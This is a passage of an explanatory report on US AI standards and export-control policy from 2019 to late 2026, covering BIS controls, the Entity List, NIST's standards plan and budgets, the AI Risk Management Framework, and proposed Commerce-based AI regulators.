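If an analyst uses a program's graphical interface to mark trucks in satellite photographs, and the program standardises these examples, learns from them and finds more trucks in the way the rule describes, the program needs a licence. The rule would not cover a program that had no graphical interface and required the analyst to supply the examples as a data file.

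The control covered a narrow subject but applied to exports to every country except Canada. BIS placed the software in a temporary category that normally lasts one year, during which the government is supposed to seek agreement from other countries. The government proposed the control to the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of countries that coordinate export controls on arms and dual-use technology. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2022) later extended the control a second time, to three years in total.

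The Internet Association (2020), a trade group, complained that even this rule was too broad. It said the rule covered widely available machine learning applications with no connection to national security, and would help foreign companies overtake American ones. The complaint is plausible, because people also search aerial images for houses, crops and roads, and the rule does not distinguish between military and civilian purposes.

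The law firm Akin Gump's *BIS Publishes a Temporary Unilateral Control* (2020) explained that BIS had made this control under an older procedure, not under the 2018 law's standards for emerging technologies. That October, the department nevertheless counted it among its emerging technology controls in *Secretary Ross Highlights Commerce Actions Supporting Strategy for Critical and Emerging Technologies*, where Ross took credit for controls on more than three dozen such technologies.

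The exact total was 37, and 24 were ingredients for chemical weapons. Two others concerned the manufacture of advanced chips, which matter to AI but have many other uses. The geospatial software was the only item clearly about AI and the only one the department marked as unilateral. Two years after listing 11 branches of AI, BIS had controlled one type of program. Industry's objections probably contributed to this, but the law also discouraged broad controls. Ross had reminded his audience in July 2019 that the law directed BIS to avoid harming American scientific and industrial leadership.

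### Chinese AI companies on the Entity List

The Entity List restricts exports according to who receives them, so BIS could act against Chinese AI companies without defining AI. In October 2019 it announced that it was adding 28 Chinese organisations to the list. *U.S. Department of Commerce Adds 28 Chinese Organizations to its Entity List* (2019) identifies them as the Xinjiang region's public security bureau, 19 bodies under it and eight companies.

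Several of the companies were leaders in Chinese AI. Elegant (2019) reported on the blacklisting of SenseTime, an image-recognition company and the world's most valuable AI startup. The Oman Observer's *US widens blacklist to include China’s top AI startups* also named Megvii, which was preparing to sell shares in Hong Kong, the speech-recognition company iFlytek, and the surveillance-equipment makers Hikvision and Dahua. Hikvision had a market value of about $42 billion.

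Ross gave human rights as the reason for the listing. He said the government would not tolerate "the brutal suppression of ethnic minorities within China", and that the listing would ensure that nobody used American technology to repress them. It could not ensure this, because a licence requirement cannot recall technology the companies already had. According to the think tank CSIS, the formal finding was that the organisations had acted against American foreign policy interests through their part in the repression and surveillance of Uighurs and other Muslim minorities.

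Ross and his department did not present the listing as part of a competition over AI. It could have helped the United States compete by making it harder for SenseTime and others on the list to buy American components, but that does not show that competition was the motive. The department's account fits its choice of targets, most of which were police bodies in Xinjiang. The approach also resembled Microsoft's proposal to restrict particular users rather than the technology itself.

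### Huawei in the standards committees

On 16 May 2019 BIS added Huawei and 68 of its affiliates to the Entity List, which caused an unexpected problem for standards work. Ross said in July that the department would license sales to Huawei that posed no threat to national security, but that the general presumption was still to deny applications.

American export controls cover technical information as well as goods. When an engineer explains an unpublished design to a standards committee, every member receives that information. If Huawei was a member, the engineer's company might have needed a licence to share the design. The company could stay silent and let others shape the standard, or contribute and risk breaking the law. The problem was widespread because Huawei's participation in standards bodies was what the department called "pervasive".

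The 2019 order called for American leadership in standards and for the protection of American technology, and the Huawei listing brought these two aims into conflict. BIS tried to clarify how the listing affected standards work with a general advisory opinion on 19 August 2019, ten days after NIST submitted a plan that called for deeper engagement in standards. The opinion evidently did not settle the matter, because the department withdrew it in June 2020 and issued a rule in its place.

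Ross presented the rule as a way of encouraging American industry to "fully engage and advocate for U.S. technologies to become international standards". It let companies disclose technology to Huawei without a licence if they met three conditions:

- **The technology is not sensitive.** It does not appear on the government's list of controlled items, or appears there only for anti-terrorism reasons.
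- **The purpose is a standard.** The company discloses the technology in order to help develop or revise a technical standard.
- **The setting is a proper standards body.** The organisation meets the definition of a voluntary consensus standards body in Circular A-119.

The department announced the rule as a telecommunications measure, but these conditions apply equally to AI. An American company could propose a test of image recognition accuracy to an international committee that included Huawei, and explain the unlisted technology behind it. The company would still need a licence to give Huawei the same information to try to make a sale. It could not use the rule to share the geospatial software described above, which BIS controlled to protect regional stability.

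The law firm DLA Piper was confident that the rule would solve the problem. But its *US Department of Commerce clears Huawei to participate in international standards organizations* (2020) also sets out the circular's demanding definition of a standards body. An industry consortium that admits members only by invitation, or an open-source project without an appeals process, could fail to meet it. The standards plan had encouraged work in consortia and open-source projects, so the rule was least certain to cover some of the groups where NIST wanted more American involvement.

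The rule also changed only the Entity List entries for Huawei and its affiliates. It did not help American engineers who sat on standards committees with SenseTime, Megvii or iFlytek, although these companies specialised in AI and had been on the list since the previous October.

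## What came of the plan?

NIST did much of the research and coordination that its standards plan called for, but the federal government mostly did not follow the plan's main recommendation, to engage more deeply in writing AI standards. In March 2022 NIST told Congress that agencies' direct participation in this work was still "minimal". NIST produced its main later work on AI, the Risk Management Framework of 2023, under a separate instruction from Congress.

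NIST's *A Report to Congress*, dated 1 March 2022, gives the fullest account of what happened. The House Appropriations Committee had requested the report and wanted part of it within 180 days of a spending law enacted in December 2020, so NIST was about eight months late. NIST was reporting on its own plan, so its admissions are more convincing than its list of successes.

### The four recommendations

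The first recommendation was to improve knowledge and coordination. An interagency subcommittee on AI created the post of federal AI standards coordinator and gave it to Elham Tabassi, chief of staff of NIST's Information Technology Laboratory. By 2020, NIST's *Fiscal Year 2021 Budget Submission to Congress* already described the agency as the coordinator. A working group of officials from across the government followed in April 2021 to share information about agencies' needs and coordinate American positions on draft standards. It resembles the board that the Information Technology Industry Council had proposed, though NIST reported no arrangement for sharing the cost of attending meetings.

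Tabassi also sent agencies a questionnaire. Nearly all said AI was relevant to their work, but they took very little direct part in writing standards for it. Some thought more involvement would be valuable but lacked the resources. Several said their needs would depend on their own operations, which made coordination difficult. Agencies consistently told NIST that strong participation required support from senior leaders. These results are unsurprising, since there was no new money and no lead agency for joining standards work.

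NIST itself was much more active. According to its budget submission, about 400 of its technical staff took part in almost 100 standards organisations and held about 100 leadership roles. These figures cover every technology, so they do not show how much of the work concerned AI.

NIST made the most progress on the second recommendation, research into trustworthiness. It began projects on explainability, bias, security, users' trust and the evaluation of AI systems, and wrote papers on them. It also started a series of public workshops in August 2020. One of the first was about bias, which NIST called a "key but insufficiently defined building block" of trustworthiness. Participants were still working out what bias in AI meant and how to measure it, so a standard limiting bias would have been premature. NIST did not credit any finished AI standard to this research.

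The third recommendation was to expand public-private partnerships. For this, NIST mainly reported research funded by the National Science Foundation, including a network of AI institutes whose partners included Amazon, Google and Intel. NIST's cybersecurity centre was also working with companies on a common vocabulary for attacks on machine learning systems. Such research can help standards committees later, but under the plan, agencies were also supposed to join more standards work early on, and the questionnaire showed that they had done little of this.

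The fourth recommendation was to engage internationally. Under this recommendation, NIST listed American support for the OECD's AI principles, although the OECD adopted them in May 2019, before NIST had published a draft of the plan. The United States later became a founding member of the Global Partnership on AI, an international group that supports research and practical projects, and signed a declaration on AI research with the United Kingdom in September 2020. In March 2021 NIST helped the State Department write a report to Congress on developing AI standards with allies.

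NIST had urged agencies in 2019 to compete for influence, but it had not yet begun its study of China's role in standards bodies. It said it would soon start the year-long project, which would cover the previous ten years. NIST planned to examine the leadership posts that China held on drafting committees, the quality of China's contributions, and whether standards for some new technologies favoured Chinese interests to the exclusion of others. It also planned to recommend ways to reduce China's influence.

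### Did the budget match the talk of leadership?

In both budget requests after the 2019 order, the Trump administration asked Congress to cut NIST's budget by more than a quarter while spending more on AI. NIST testified to Congress that the first request, for fiscal 2020, supported the administration's efforts to "lead the industries of the future".

The requested sums in the table come from NIST's *Fiscal Year 2020 Budget Submission to Congress* and its submission for fiscal year 2021. The enacted sums come from two American Institute of Physics (AIP) articles, *Final FY20 Appropriations* (AIP, 2020) and *Final FY21 Appropriations* (Schwarber, 2021).

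| | Fiscal 2020 | Fiscal 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| NIST's total budget: requested | $686.8 million (down 30%) | $737.5 million (down 28.6%) |
| NIST's total budget: enacted | $1.03 billion | $1.03 billion |
| Increase for AI: requested | $8 million | $25 million |
| Increase for AI: enacted | $8 million | At least $6.5 million |

AI was a small part of NIST's budget throughout. The 2020 request would have cut NIST's total budget but brought AI spending to $24 million, or 3.5% of the reduced total. Congress approved the AI increase but rejected the overall cut, so AI's share came to about 2.3%. If NIST started from $24 million the next year, the 2021 request would have raised the share to almost 7%, and the minimum increase Congress required raised it to about 3%.

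The $25 million was the clearest attempt to pay for the standards plan. NIST said the money would help it work toward the "deeper, consistent, and long-term engagement" the plan had called for. The money would have paid for data sets, research and places to test AI in automated factories. NIST expected to have 24 well-documented AI data sets available by 2025 with the increase, and only four without it.

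The White House said that the 2021 budget followed the order's instruction to prioritise AI. This is true of the AI request alone, but AI funding would have grown while NIST as a whole became much smaller. A NIST presentation lists the "priority on Artificial Intelligence" alongside a 13.5% cut to research. Daniel Castro had warned against this kind of reshuffling in 2019.

Both requests would also have cut $4.5 million from NIST's Standards Coordination Office, which coordinates standards policy across the government. Most of this cut appears to concern a programme for bringing government inventions to market. The rest would have ended grants for teaching university students about standards, even though the administration wanted more American leadership in the field.

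Congress protected NIST as a whole, but in 2021 the increase it guaranteed for AI was only about a quarter of what the administration had requested. Congress therefore shares responsibility for how little money reached the standards plan.

### Stanford's check on the 2019 order

Three researchers at Stanford University carried out the main independent assessment. They looked for public evidence that officials had met 45 requirements in the 2019 order, a 2020 order on the government's own use of AI, and the AI in Government Act of 2020. Stanford HAI's *Implementation Challenges to Three Pillars of America’s AI Strategy* (2022) reports that they found such evidence for fewer than 40% of the requirements, and that "implementation has been lacking".

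Lawrence, Cui and Ho's later conference paper, *The Bureaucratic Challenge to AI Governance* (2023), gives separate figures for each order. They found that officials had carried out 39% of the 2019 order's requirements and failed to carry out 4%. They could not determine whether the other 57% had been carried out. (Two column headings in the paper's summary table are swapped, as its text makes clear.) The researchers relied on public documents, so agencies may have done more than these figures show.

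They counted the standards plan among the successes because NIST published it, but they did not measure whether agencies followed its advice.

The plan still compares well with the budget office's memorandum on AI regulation, which was due at the same time but came out in November 2020, more than a year late. Agencies with regulatory powers then had until May 2021 to publish plans for complying with the memorandum. Lawrence and her colleagues identified 41 agencies that were probably covered and found plans from only five by November 2022, including one from the Department of Energy with "None" written in every section.

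Commerce was among the 36 agencies that had published nothing, although Ross had left office before the deadline. The budget office had not said which agencies had to respond, so some may have thought they were exempt. Most agencies seem to have treated the memorandum as optional, even though it formally had more force.

Lawrence and colleagues blamed vague instructions and a shortage of expertise, staff and committed leadership. Agencies had given NIST similar reasons for staying out of standards work. The researchers also found that the government had still not created an official job category for AI specialists. NIST had been working on one with the Office of Personnel Management, as part of the career path that Congress wanted for standards experts.

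### Where the Risk Management Framework came from

In January 2023, NIST published its AI Risk Management Framework, a guide for organisations that build or use AI. It divides their work into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. A hospital with a diagnostic system, for example, would decide who is responsible for it, work out whom its errors could harm, test how often the errors occur, and act on the results. Lawrence and colleagues called the framework helpful but noted that adoption is voluntary.

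The 2019 plan had called for research on managing risk, but it did not propose that NIST write a framework.

In the defence act for fiscal 2021, Congress required NIST to work with public and private organisations on a voluntary framework for trustworthy AI. The framework had to provide standards, guidelines and methods for developing trustworthy systems, assessing their trustworthiness and reducing their risks. It also had to establish common definitions for qualities such as explainability, safety, robustness, privacy and fairness. Privacy and fairness were missing from the final list of trustworthy qualities in the 2019 plan.

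According to Schwarber, Congress similarly told NIST in its spending instructions for the same year to set up a process, open to many interested groups, for developing a framework on the "reliability, robustness, and trustworthiness of AI systems". This wording is close to that of the 2019 order, so the order may have influenced Congress even though neither the order nor the plan called for the framework.

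The plan had dealt mainly with how officials should take part in committees run by others, but NIST wrote the framework itself after consulting companies and researchers. The framework is therefore government guidance, not a voluntary consensus standard. NIST could finish it without waiting for a committee to agree, but it could not require anyone to use it.

### From engagement to "dominance"

President Joe Biden's administration kept the private-sector-led approach to standards. In May 2023 it launched a national standards strategy for critical and emerging technologies and put NIST in charge of carrying it out. In NIST's *National Standards Strategy for Critical and Emerging Technology (NSSCET) Release*, the agency's director called this approach vital and said the United States did not aim to exclude any country from the international system.

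Two changes at that time addressed problems that had held back the 2019 plan. The National Science Foundation revised its policies to encourage the researchers it funds to take part in standards work. BIS issued a rule for standards work involving organisations on the Entity List, whereas its 2020 rule had covered only Huawei and its affiliates.

Biden's October 2023 order on AI led to another standards plan, about global engagement. NIST released a draft in spring 2024, along with three other documents on AI. It published the final version that summer and a revised edition in 2025. Like the 2019 plan, the new one gave NIST a way to organise cooperation but no authority over the committees.

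NIST had declined to propose a national AI testbed in 2019, but by 2024 it had set up the AI Safety Institute, whose main job was to test AI. NIST's *SCSP AI Expo for National Competitiveness*, a speech by its director in May 2024, describes plans for the institute to evaluate the safety of AI models and write guidelines. More than 200 companies, research groups and other organisations were working with the institute through a consortium.

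In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, Trump's new Secretary of Commerce, announced that he would turn the institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He said that innovators "will no longer be limited by these standards" (U.S. Department of Commerce, *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, 2025). This was misleading, because NIST had no power to make companies follow its AI guidance.

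The centre kept much of the testing work but concentrated on national security. Its tasks included:

- making voluntary agreements with AI developers and evaluating their systems for risks such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons;
- assessing the AI systems of foreign adversaries, including the possibility of hidden backdoors;
- helping companies develop voluntary standards;
- opposing foreign regulation that the government considered burdensome, and working with another part of NIST to "ensure U.S. dominance of international AI standards".

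The word "dominance" is stronger than "leadership", the word used in 2019, and is hard to reconcile with Circular A-119, under which no single interest may dominate a standards body. Open talk of dominance might weaken American influence by giving foreign members a reason to distrust American proposals.

### Commerce's role in late 2026

The 2019 order still appears to be in force. Stanford HAI's *Tracking U.S. Executive Action on AI* describes Biden's 2023 order as rescinded, but not the 2019 order. Whether the order is still in force matters little in practice for the standards plan, because NIST met the order's only deadline for the plan in 2019.

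Commerce does not always lead the government's work on frontier models, the most advanced AI systems. An executive order assigned work on the secure deployment of these models to the Treasury, the Department of War and the Department of Homeland Security, which were to consult the Secretary of Commerce through the director of NIST. CNAS, a Washington think tank that analysed the order, expected that splitting responsibility among three departments would cause continuing friction (CNAS, 2026).

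Some members of Congress want to give Commerce a much stronger role. Transformer (December 2026), in "The strongest AI bills yet", described three major proposals, each of which would create an AI regulator inside the department. All three provide for evaluations and would allow the government to block dangerous models. They differ in other ways:

| Proposal | Main features |
|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan) | No binding federal safety standards |
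| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Developers would need approval before releasing an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside AI companies; liability for unintended actions that harm others; possible limits on how fast capabilities grow |

None of these proposals had become law by early December 2026, and most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to start.

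Under the 2019 standards plan, NIST could help develop a safety test and argue for it in a committee, but a company whose new model performed badly on the test could ignore the result and release the model. Under any of the three proposals, the government could stop the release if it judged the model dangerous. Under Schiff's bill, the company would need permission to release the model even if it had passed the test.

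A regulator would also make the unfinished work on standards more urgent, because officials who can block a model need tests that reliably separate dangerous models from safe ones. Companies would have an incentive to help write those tests, which is an incentive the safety groups had found missing in 2019.
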